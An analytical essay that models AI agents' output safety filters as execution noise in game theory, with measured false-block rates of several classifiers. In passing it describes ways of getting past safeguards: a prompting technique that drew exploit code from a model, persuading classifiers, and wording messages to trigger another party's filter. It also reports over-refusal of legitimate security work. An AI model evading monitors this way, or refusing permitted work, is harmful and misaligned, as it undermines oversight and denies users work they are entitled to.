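# Imperfect Output Filters as Execution Noise in Games Between AI Agents

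## Output filters, their errors, and the games agents play

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as talk, for example by sending messages, placing orders or running commands. Companies that deploy agents commonly add an output filter, a second program that checks what the agent is about to send or do and either allows or blocks it. These filters make mistakes, and when two agents are dealing with each other, a mistake means that what happens differs from what one agent chose, while the other agent sees only what happened. Game theorists were studying this kind of error, which they call a "trembling hand", long before language models existed.

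Suppose a garden-centre chain's buying agent is haggling with a fertiliser wholesaler's sales agent. The buyer's agent writes an honest offer of $400 a tonne for forty tonnes of ammonium nitrate, to be delivered in March. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertiliser but also an ingredient of explosives, so the filter on the buyer's side gives the message a high score for weapons content and blocks it. The wholesaler's agent, which was due a counter-offer, receives nothing, or perhaps a canned message saying that the other side can't help with that. Meanwhile, a second customer is asking about the same forty tonnes. To the wholesaler's agent, the blocked offer looks much like a buyer walking away or stalling for a better price.

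These two firms are made up, but agents already bargain for real ones. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let agents trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once trading had begun, so nobody was there to notice if a message failed to arrive.

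A lost message can reduce a deal's value by delaying it, even if the agents still reach agreement. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models and found that the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, where the theoretical benchmark took 1.25. Under their assumed costs of delay, the extra rounds consumed between 21 and 34 percent of the value that an ideal deal would have created. They deliberately left out the approval layers and sign-off gates of a real procurement system because these make it hard to tell bargaining skill from compliance with an outside constraint. Their figures therefore describe negotiations in which every offer arrives.

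### From a score to a verdict

Most of the output filters discussed here are classifiers, programs (often themselves language models) that sort what they receive into "allow" and "block". *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input guardrails, which examine the request before the model runs, from output guardrails, which act on what the model produces before anyone sees it or any machine executes it. An output filter therefore comes between the action the agent chose (the intended action) and the action that takes effect (the executed action). The counterparty (the agent on the other side) sees the executed action but usually not the intended one.

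Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this sort for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Before a risky command runs, a classifier receives the user's messages and the command. Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve the command.

A classifier typically computes a score, often an estimate of the probability that the output is prohibited, and the people who deploy it choose a threshold above which the filter blocks. The rule can also use more than one threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a guard that scores a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the model is still writing. It judges the text unsafe as soon as any one token scores at least 0.975, or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold lets the guard catch a very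 short harmful answer, and the lower one catches a text that drifts gradually into harm. In Claude Code, the first-stage classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking, so the wording of the instruction affects how readily it blocks, as a threshold would.

A filter can err by stopping a permitted action (a false block, or false positive) or by letting a prohibited one through (a missed block, or false negative). The share of permitted actions that the filter stops is α, and the share of prohibited actions that it stops is d, so the rate of missed blocks is 1 − d. A perfect filter would have α = 0 and d = 1.

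Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter handles 1,000 permitted offers and 50 prohibited ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it stops 5 of the permitted offers and 35 of the prohibited ones, so α is 0.5 percent and the missed-block rate is 30 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 stops 46 of the prohibited offers but also 40 of the permitted ones, so the missed-block rate falls to 8 percent and α rises to 4 percent. Lowering the threshold can only add blocks, and because the scores of permitted and prohibited offers overlap, some of the added blocks fall on permitted offers. If a gardener and a bomb-maker place identically worded orders, no threshold can separate them.

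The example also shows why an observer can't interpret a block from α alone. At the lower threshold the filter blocks only one permitted offer in 25, yet 40 of its 86 blocks, nearly half, fall on permitted offers. That share depends on how common prohibited offers are. If the wholesaler's agent could detect that a filter had intervened, it would need this share to estimate how likely it was that the buyer had attempted a prohibited offer.

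The trade-off holds for a given classifier, but a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their guard often classified the prompt and ignored the answer. Retraining it on matched safe and unsafe answers removed 38 percent of its false positives and raised its overall benchmark score. Adding a second filter can still reduce one error while increasing the other. Anthropic added a slower reasoning stage after Claude Code's quick first filter, which cut false blocks on real traffic from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. On a small set of real overreaching commands, however, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

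α is partly a deliberate choice by the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch, so that fewer harmful requests would slip past. The developer accepted some false blocks as a result, but much of the burden falls on the user and whoever the user is dealing with.

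The usual procedure for choosing a filter's threshold does not guarantee its error rate in deployment, as Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard*. A team might pick a threshold that gives a 2 percent false-positive rate on its test data and then see a different rate in use. The scores the researchers obtained from a language model also took only ten or eleven distinct values, so only about that many thresholds would give different results.

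### Blocks, refusals and lists

People use "refusal" both for a model declining a request and for a filter blocking the model's output. Anthropic lists training a model to decline dangerous requests as one safeguard and separate classifiers as another. If the buyer's agent itself declines to bid for ammonium nitrate, even for a poor reason, its intended and executed actions are the same. If a filter stops the bid, the garden centres still lose their fertiliser, but the agent's intended action, making an offer, was not executed.

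The software can hide this distinction. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request, the developer's program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". The program can usually also read a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm. Whoever wrote the program decides what the counterparty learns.

A fixed list of forbidden actions removes moves from the game, whereas a filter leaves them available but gives them a chance of failure. If a firm's software rejects every order above $50,000, an agent that knows the rule can plan as though such orders did not exist. Some useful checks are fixed rules of this kind. The weakest models in the experiments of Liang and Xu accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and a program that calculates the profit before signing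 could catch those contracts without any learned judgement about content.

Real systems mix the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", categories such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, which the classifier is never supposed to approve. The rule is fixed, but a classifier still has to recognise whether a command falls under it, and it can make either kind of error in doing so.

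### What takes the place of a blocked action

The filter's verdict settles only that the intended action will not go ahead. What happens instead, the replacement action, is a separate decision, which Lenin and colleagues leave to the application around their guard. The main options are these:

- Nothing: the text breaks off or the message never leaves.
- A refusal message: the recipient gets a notice that the system has declined, with or without a reason.
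- A weaker model's answer: Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes passing flagged requests to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.
- A retry: Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for another route.
- A referral to a human: Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

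A filter can refer a case for review without waiting for a series of blocks. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that referred the half of its cases with the lowest confidence cut its error on the remainder from 17.2 to 5.5 percent. Somebody then has to judge the referred cases, and in a negotiation the counterparty has to wait for that judgment.

Pandya and colleagues argue that inaction can also do harm, and give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car that is speeding toward an obstacle. Their guardrail pairs the monitor with a fallback policy. If the monitor predicts that the proposed action will lead to trouble, the system carries out a safer action that it has learned for that situation. A purchasing agent ten minutes before a deadline faces a milder version of this problem, since silence may amount to rejecting the deal.

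### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

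In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. For the two trading agents, cooperating might mean describing their stock and needs truthfully, and defecting might mean slightly misrepresenting them. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best reply whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

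The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In trade, the stag might be a joint delivery scheme that pays off only if both firms commit to it.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a player has no incentive to cheat a partner who hunts stag, since hunting stag too yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so the better action depends on what a player expects the other to do. If the other hunts stag with probability p, stag yields 4p on average and hare always yields 3, so stag is better only when p is above three quarters.

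Agents that trade every month play a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times and each can base its next action on earlier rounds. Repetition can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect in every later round. The first to defect gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). If the players expect at least one more round on average, an agent gains nothing overall by defecting.

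That reasoning assumes that the chosen action always takes effect, so a player can infer the other's choice from the outcome. With a filter in between, an agent may cooperate but appear to have defected, and a partner following the rule above would punish it permanently for a classifier's error. A more forgiving partner could be exploited, because an agent that really did defect could blame the filter. No published experiment appears to have put a deployed safety filter inside a game of this kind, so any account of what changes when both sides know that actions sometimes fail has to draw on theory, experiments with people, and separate measurements of filters and agents.

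## Modelling a filter as a random change to the chosen action

The simplest model of a filter is a table that gives, for each action an agent might choose, the probability that each possible action takes effect. Suppose each of the two trading firms runs a filter meant to stop misleading statements, and a blocked message is never sent. The filter stops a share α of truthful messages and a share d of misleading ones.

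| Intended action | Truthful message arrives | Misleading message arrives | Nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful message | 1 − α | 0 | α |
| Misleading message | 0 | 1 − d | d |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to 1. The last column gives the replacement action. If the software sent a standard stock list in place of every blocked message, α and d would move to a column for that list.

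The game depends on how often each intended action fails, whether or not the filter was right to stop it. This differs from how often the filter makes mistakes, because even a correct block changes the agent's action, and one kind of mistake, the missed block, leaves it as chosen.

### A new game with averaged payoffs

An agent facing this table can choose a row but not what finally happens. To find what a pair of choices is worth, take every pair of executed actions that could result, multiply each payoff by its probability, and add up. Let F(x | a) be the probability that x takes effect when the first agent chooses a, and G(y | b) the same for the second agent. If u(x, y) is the first agent's payoff from the executed actions, its expected payoff from the intended ones is

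U(a, b) = Σ F(x | a) · G(y | b) · u(x, y), summed over all x and y.

These averages are the payoffs of a new game, in which the players choose intended actions and nothing goes wrong.

The firms' prisoner's dilemma, in which being truthful counts as cooperating, has no payoffs for silence, so suppose that if either message fails to arrive, the deal falls through and both firms earn 1. Let α be 0.1 and d be 0.7, so that a truthful message arrives with probability 0.9 and a misleading one with probability 0.3. If both agents intend to cooperate, both messages arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each agent's expected payoff is 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.62. If only one is truthful, both messages arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The misleading agent's expected payoff is then 0.27 × 5 + 0.73 × 1 = 2.08, and the truthful agent's is 0.27 × 0 + 0.73 × 1 = 0.73.

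| | Other intends to cooperate | Other intends to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to cooperate | 2.62, 2.62 | 0.73, 2.08 |
| Intends to defect | 2.08, 0.73 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, so the filter has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt.

This depends on what silence is worth. Suppose instead that each firm has promised to send the other a delivery schedule, and that defecting means keeping it back. A blocked schedule then has the same effect as a withheld one. The filter has nothing to inspect when an agent sends nothing, so d drops out, and the only possible change is from cooperation to defection, with probability α. With α still at 0.1, the table becomes:

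| | Other intends to cooperate | Other intends to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to cooperate | 2.89, 2.89 | 0.1, 4.6 |
| Intends to defect | 4.6, 0.1 | 1, 1 |

Here, defecting is still the better reply to either choice. Both tables are calculated from assumed payoffs and error rates. The calculations also assume that the two filters err independently and that the agents care only about average payoffs.

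### The trembling hand

Game theorists first used such errors to test equilibria. Suppose a buyer earns 2 and a wholesaler 4 if the buyer does not ask for a discount. If the buyer asks, the wholesaler can grant the discount, which gives each 3, or cancel the contract, which gives each 0. The wholesaler threatens to cancel. A buyer that believes the threat doesn't ask, so the wholesaler never has to carry it out, and making it doesn't lower the wholesaler's payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the wholesaler would do better to grant the discount if the buyer did ask.

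Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a test that rules out equilibria of this kind. The test gives every action a small probability of happening by mistake, then examines the equilibria as those probabilities shrink to zero. If the buyer asks by mistake with probability ε, planning to cancel costs the wholesaler 3ε on average. The wholesaler therefore plans to grant the discount, and a buyer that foresees this asks for the discount. An equilibrium that passes the test is called trembling-hand perfect. To pass, it has to survive only one pattern of rare mistakes, as *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* explains, so passing does not show that it withstands every kind of noise.

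Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, made the test stricter by introducing proper equilibrium. If one mistake reduces a player's payoff more than another, its probability can be at most a small fraction ε of the other's, and ε also shrinks to zero. Every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but some perfect equilibria are not proper.

One explanation for why worse mistakes would be rarer comes from a model that looks much more like a filter. In *Fall back equilibrium*, Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012) assume that a player's chosen action may be blocked, so the player picks a back-up action beforehand. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) extends this to a full ranking of actions. If each action has a 2 percent chance of being unavailable, a player with three actions carries out its first choice 98 percent of the time, its second about 2 percent and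 its third about 0.04 percent. The player ranks the actions by payoff, so the worst ones come last and are played least often. In two-player games, this procedure selects exactly Myerson's proper equilibria.

With most filters, however, the developer chooses the replacement action and has no reason to choose the one that reduces the agent's payoff the least. A retry is the exception, because the agent picks its own second choice.

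All these models concern implementation errors, in which the wrong action takes effect. In a perception error, the right action takes effect but a player misreads it. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, separates misreading the opponent's action from misreading one's own. His example of misreading the opponent's action is the Soviet Union's 1983 shooting-down of a Korean airliner that had strayed into prohibited airspace. Perception errors don't affect a player that always defects, because it ignores what it sees, but implementation errors do.

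An output filter causes implementation errors. If nobody tells the blocked agent, it also misperceives its own action, so the two errors always occur together, whereas Ioannou's model draws them independently. A filter on incoming messages can cause perception errors by hiding what the other side did. The type of error may affect how much harm a filter does. In an earlier simulation of evolving strategies, *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) found that perception errors reduced the strategies' success more than implementation errors did.

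### Where filters differ from trembles

Selten uses mistakes to choose among equilibria, so their probability goes to zero at the end of the calculation, but a filter's error rate stays at the level set by the developer's threshold. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) distinguishes two reasons for adding noise to a game: the players may not be perfectly rational, or the game as written may leave something out. Selten adds noise for the first reason. The second fits a filter better, since the agent chooses correctly and the payoff table leaves out the filter.

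Textbook trembles can turn any action into any other, so models that use them assume every action has some chance of occurring. A filter mostly turns acting into not acting, and in the discount example this assumption fails. A filter on the buyer's side can stop a request but can't create one, so a buyer that never intends to ask never asks by accident. The wholesaler then never has to act on its threat, and the bad equilibrium survives.

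The direction of the errors also affects the payoffs. Ioannou's model has the same payoffs as the firms' prisoner's dilemma, but its errors can turn either action into the other. With a 10 percent error rate, two players that always try to defect each earn 1.29 a round in his model, because each sometimes cooperates by accident. They each earn exactly 1 under a filter that can only turn sending a schedule into withholding it. Two players that always try to cooperate each earn 2.89 in both cases, so two-way errors narrow the gap between cooperating and defecting pairs more than a filter does.

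A filter's error rate also depends on content. Suppose 95 percent of a buyer's messages are routine and face a 0.2 percent chance of a false block, while the other 5 percent mention ammonium nitrate and face a 10 percent chance. The overall α is about 0.7 percent, which is a poor guide to either group. Models of noisy games commonly assume one error rate for all actions and situations, and this variation breaks that assumption. It doesn't by itself contradict Selten or Myerson, whose trembles may already vary from one decision to another, as Bergin and Lipman (1996) point out in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. It can contradict Myerson's ordering, though, by making the costlier failure more frequent. For example, the wording of a $16,000 order for forty tonnes of ammonium nitrate at $400 a tonne makes it more likely to be blocked than a note confirming the warehouse's opening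 hours.

A further problem is that repeated attempts may not fail independently. If they did, each with probability 4 percent, three attempts in a row would fail about 6 times in 100,000. But if a classifier always gives the same text the same score, a message it blocks once will be blocked every time it is resent unchanged, so the chance of three failures is still 4 percent. Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II*, remark that a game-playing program may keep proposing an action that their filter keeps replacing with doing nothing, although they did not measure how often this happens.

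Game theory can model persistent failures with a "behavioural type", a player bound to a fixed way of playing. A buyer whose every ammonium nitrate offer fails is close to this. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, approximates equilibria by adding small probabilities of such types and slight changes to the payoffs. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, the equilibria he obtains are the ones that pass a version of Selten's test. Persistence may therefore matter little when the affected agents are very rare, but his result concerns what happens as their probability approaches zero, not when one offer in ten is unsendable.

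Errors can also affect several agents at once. Van Damme's survey excludes any correlation between players' actions that the rules of the game do not explicitly allow, and the averaging formula above also treats errors as independent by multiplying the two filters' probabilities. If both firms use one classifier that blocks either both schedules or neither, two cooperators earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.80 each, compared with 2.89 under independent errors.

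Finally, no player can alter the probability of a tremble. If a rival can word its message so that the buyer sets off its own filter by quoting that message in a reply, α depends partly on the rival's choice, and a fixed table no longer describes the filter.

### When varying error rates change the outcome

Content-dependence can affect which equilibrium a group of agents settles on. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population whose members tend to switch to whichever action is currently doing better, but occasionally change actions at random. The paper calls these random changes mutations. Without mutations, a group that reaches either equilibrium of a game like the stag hunt can stay there forever. Mutations occasionally move the group from one equilibrium to the other, and as they become rarer, the group spends nearly all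 its time in the equilibrium that takes more simultaneous mutations to upset.

Bergin and Lipman show how much this depends on equal mutation rates. In their example, two players earn 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first action earns 0 and the other earns 4. Suppose the first action is joining a shared delivery scheme, the second is using one's own lorries, and ten firms each deal with all the others every month. Each firm chooses its best response to what the others did the month before, so it joins only if more than 60 percent of them joined. It then takes four simultaneous errors to break up a scheme that everyone has joined, but seven to start one when everyone uses their own lorries.

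With an error rate of 1 percent everywhere, four or more of the ten firms err together about once in 500,000 months, and seven or more about once in 800 billion. The firms therefore spend almost all their time using their own lorries, although they would all earn more in the scheme. Suppose instead that the error rate is only 0.01 percent when the scheme is running or close to running, perhaps because its members use a standard form that rarely triggers a filter. Four or more firms then err together about once in 50 trillion months, so the scheme is harder to upset than the use of own lorries, even though it still takes fewer errors to upset it.

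The general theorem covers any process with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state has its own error rate, and the theorem requires three things:

1. With all error rates at zero, the process is the original one, and the probabilities of moving between states change continuously with the rates.
2. With all error rates above zero, the process can get from any state to any other, possibly in several steps.
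3. The probabilities of leaving a state depend on the error rate in that state and on no other error rate.

Under these conditions, any long-run pattern that is possible without errors is also the limit of the process with errors if the error rates shrink to zero in a suitable way. In the delivery example, depending on the error rates, the firms may spend nearly all their time in the scheme, nearly all of it outside, or any mixture of the two. Knowing that there is noise is therefore not enough to predict where the group will end up.

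Unequal error rates generally have to shrink at different speeds to change which equilibrium the limit selects. In the usual versions of the model, if one rate is always a hundred times another, the limit selects the same equilibrium as equal rates would. In the delivery example, rates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent favour the scheme, but rates of one in a million and one in a hundred million favour separate lorries again. Since a deployed filter's error rates don't shrink towards zero, the limit may be a poor guide, and the calculation has to use the actual rates.

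Economists have tried to restore the original prediction by explaining where mistakes come from. van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let the probability of a mistake depend on the players' incentives. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), their approach weighs the payoff a player would lose by a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. Mistakes then become rarer in the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, whose action is the better choice if the other player is equally likely to take either action. In the delivery example, that action is using one's own lorries. But a content filter's decision isn't based on how much money the agent will lose from a block, so this defence doesn't apply to filters. Bergin and Lipman ask for a concrete model of what mistakes are and why they arise, and a filter at least provides one whose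 error rates people can measure.

Their theorem does not cover a filter that can only stop a firm from joining, because such a filter violates the second condition. Once all ten firms use their own lorries, no block can restart the scheme. Bergin and Lipman also give a weaker condition, which allows the process to leave some states for good, but only states that would not have lasted without errors either. The one-way filter violates this too, because the scheme would have lasted forever without errors. The firms therefore end up using their own lorries whatever the error rates, which affect only how long that takes. With independent blocks, a scheme that starts with all ten firms lasts about 2,300 months on average if α is 4 percent, and about 78 months if it is 10 percent.

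## Measured error rates of deployed and tested filters

How long the firms' delivery scheme lasts depends heavily on α, so a useful prediction needs a fairly exact value. Published figures range from zero to 44 percent. Much of that spread comes from what the tests contained and how strictly the developer set the filter. Some arises because one team counted single messages and another counted whole conversations.

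### One design, several rates

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with weapons. One screens the user's request, and the other screens the model's answer as it appears. The researchers trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers, but the paper is still a good record of how much α can vary within one design.

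The researchers prioritized robustness in the prototype, which refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained a version aimed only at chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations randomly sampled from real traffic, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Classifiers built by the same method from a different constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 percent on production traffic.

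The 0.38 percent is an average over all chatbot traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the classifiers blocked 3.4 percent, in addition to the 3.6 percent that the model itself declined. On exam questions, the false-positive rate was 1.50 percent for the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05 percent for the chemistry part of GPQA, which is far more difficult. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the classifiers lacked the chemistry knowledge to recognise hard questions as harmless. Larger classifiers, set to be equally robust against attacks, generally had lower false-positive rates.

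Suppose the buyer's agent in a negotiation has to send ten messages, each with the same independent chance of being falsely blocked. The chance that the filter stops at least one of them is about 4 percent at a false-block rate of 0.38 percent, 29 percent at 3.4 percent, and 95 percent at 26.05 percent. None of the test sets consists of purchase orders, so the rate for an offer to buy ammonium nitrate is unknown.

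### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's next design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activations that uses very little compute, screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier. The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", which recorded verdicts without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

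The 0.05 percent flag rate includes correct flags, but if nearly all queries are harmless, the average α can't be much above 0.05 percent even if every flag was a mistake.

The paper's comparison of 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent probably overstates the improvement, because the older figure was a rise in refusals per conversation and the newer one is a rate per query. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older two-classifier design had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent on production traffic. Two intermediate designs had rates of 0.038 and 0.036 percent, both lower than the final system's. The final system mainly offered much lower compute use and better resistance to attack.

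Two filters with the same average refusal rate can also make different mistakes. The team calibrated the probe and two separate classifiers so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the others. A firm comparing only the average rates would miss this difference, which a chemical supplier would probably notice.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

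Anthropic chose a high α for Claude Fable 5 at launch, then changed it twice within two months. The figures are Anthropic's own unless another source is named. The model came out on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

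This figure includes both correct and false blocks. It is a share of sessions, each of which may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25 percent chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9 percent of sessions would include a fallback. A high rate per session can therefore reflect a low rate per message. The session rate is the relevant one for an agent that needs all 20 messages to arrive.

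The average also hides very large differences between subjects. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. For a biology teacher, α was close to 1, while most users never saw a fallback. Outside measurements are scarce. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because benchmark tasks are not a sample of ordinary sessions.

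The high α came from the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic also blocks the ambiguous requests beyond the margin, such as a request to find security vulnerabilities, which could serve defence or attack. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour, so if the classifier's boundary sits well within the range of harmless requests, an attacker who gets slightly past it obtains something that was probably harmless.

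A false block inside the margin is hardly a tremble, because the developer knows roughly which requests fall there and intends to stop them. The block still looks like noise to a counterparty that doesn't know where the boundary lies.

The first change came at the end of June, after Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work and found that several weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier against the technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags benign coding and debugging more often. Anthropic gave no number for the additional false blocks, so outsiders can't weigh them against the improvement.

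The second change, in August, went in the opposite direction. Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its own testing, counting both correct and mistaken fallbacks. The company checked that the classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research content (research that could serve good or bad ends), but published no rate for this either.

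By September, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. This may be partly because of how false positives are defined. According to the page, a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and drug design still fall back to another model. The policy covers these questions, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question counts as correct. The researcher still doesn't get Fable 5's answer, so some honest players can have a high failure rate even when the false-positive rate is low.

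The help page gives no rate for cybersecurity but warns users to expect frequent fallbacks even on routine tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, a later model, falls back less often on such requests. The help page also gives some evidence that errors persist. The original request stays in the conversation after a fallback, so a user who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger another one. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so α depends on more than what the user or agent writes.

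### How wording changes the rate

Error rates can differ widely between tasks within one subject. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, but the rate was 43.8 percent for hardening a system against attack, 34.3 percent for analysing malware, and zero for reading logs.

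Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Removing statements that the work was authorised lowered the refusal rate from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

These refusals came from the models themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about output filters. But a filter is often a language model judging the same kind of text. If it reacts the same way, a buyer's agent could make a block more likely by mentioning its explosives-precursor licence.

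### Filters on what agents do

Error rates measured on chat are of little use for judging a filter that checks commands, payments or emails. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested a filter of this kind that combines fixed rules, a trained classifier and a language model that judges unclear cases. Fokou left the agent out and fed 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions straight into the filter. In the default configuration, the filter blocked 277 of the attacks and none of the legitimate actions. In the maximum-security configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, which raised α from 0 to 36 percent.

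The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It was trained on prompt injections, instructions hidden in text to hijack a model, and it mistook ordinary file changes, emails and web requests for them with a confidence of 1.00. Emails and web requests are much of what a trading agent sends. Presumably the classifier would make the same mistake on every retry. The other four false blocks came from the language model, which sees the proposed action but not the conversation around it. Its verdicts vary between runs, and Fokou notes that these blocks might not recur. A single filter can therefore produce both errors that persist across retries and errors that behave more like independent trembles.

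The default result of zero false positives is less reassuring than it sounds because it comes from only 50 trials. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 5.8 percent would produce no false blocks in 50 trials about one time in twenty. Fokou had also adjusted the filter in response to testing before it produced these figures, exempting seven types of action because the classifier misfired on them and adding rules after early tests exposed gaps.

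For coding agents, the earlier figures for Claude Code's two-stage classifier (0.4 percent false blocks, 17 percent missed blocks) are a better guide to ordinary work because they come from real use, though they are also company figures.

### Rates that drift

A developer's update can change α suddenly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch, the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. One question can't establish an error rate, but an agent that had learned from the first attempt to expect a switch would have been wrong within days.

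α can also change while the filter stays the same, because the inputs change. If the garden centres buy seed in autumn and fertiliser in spring, their messages will set off a weapons classifier more often in spring. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that such changes are silent. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 95 to 80 percent produces no error message, and the team running it won't know unless somebody checks its verdicts against correct labels.

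Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares a classifier's most recent scores with a stored reference sample by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If 90 percent of the reference scores but only 60 percent of the recent scores are below 0.3, the gap is at least 30 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit set from runs in which nothing changed. Across 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, it detected 86.8 percent of the changes. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

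The test was probably easier than detecting real drift. Leong mostly replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, which shifts the scores a lot even if the classifier remains accurate. The results therefore don't show that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. On mixed production traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless the monitor was first recalibrated on similar traffic. An alarm is a reason to measure α again, but it doesn't provide the new value.

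### Why missed blocks are harder to count

Users notice when a filter blocks a harmless question and can report it, as Anthropic's help page asks them to. When a filter fails to block something it should have, the user receives an ordinary answer and has no reason to report it.

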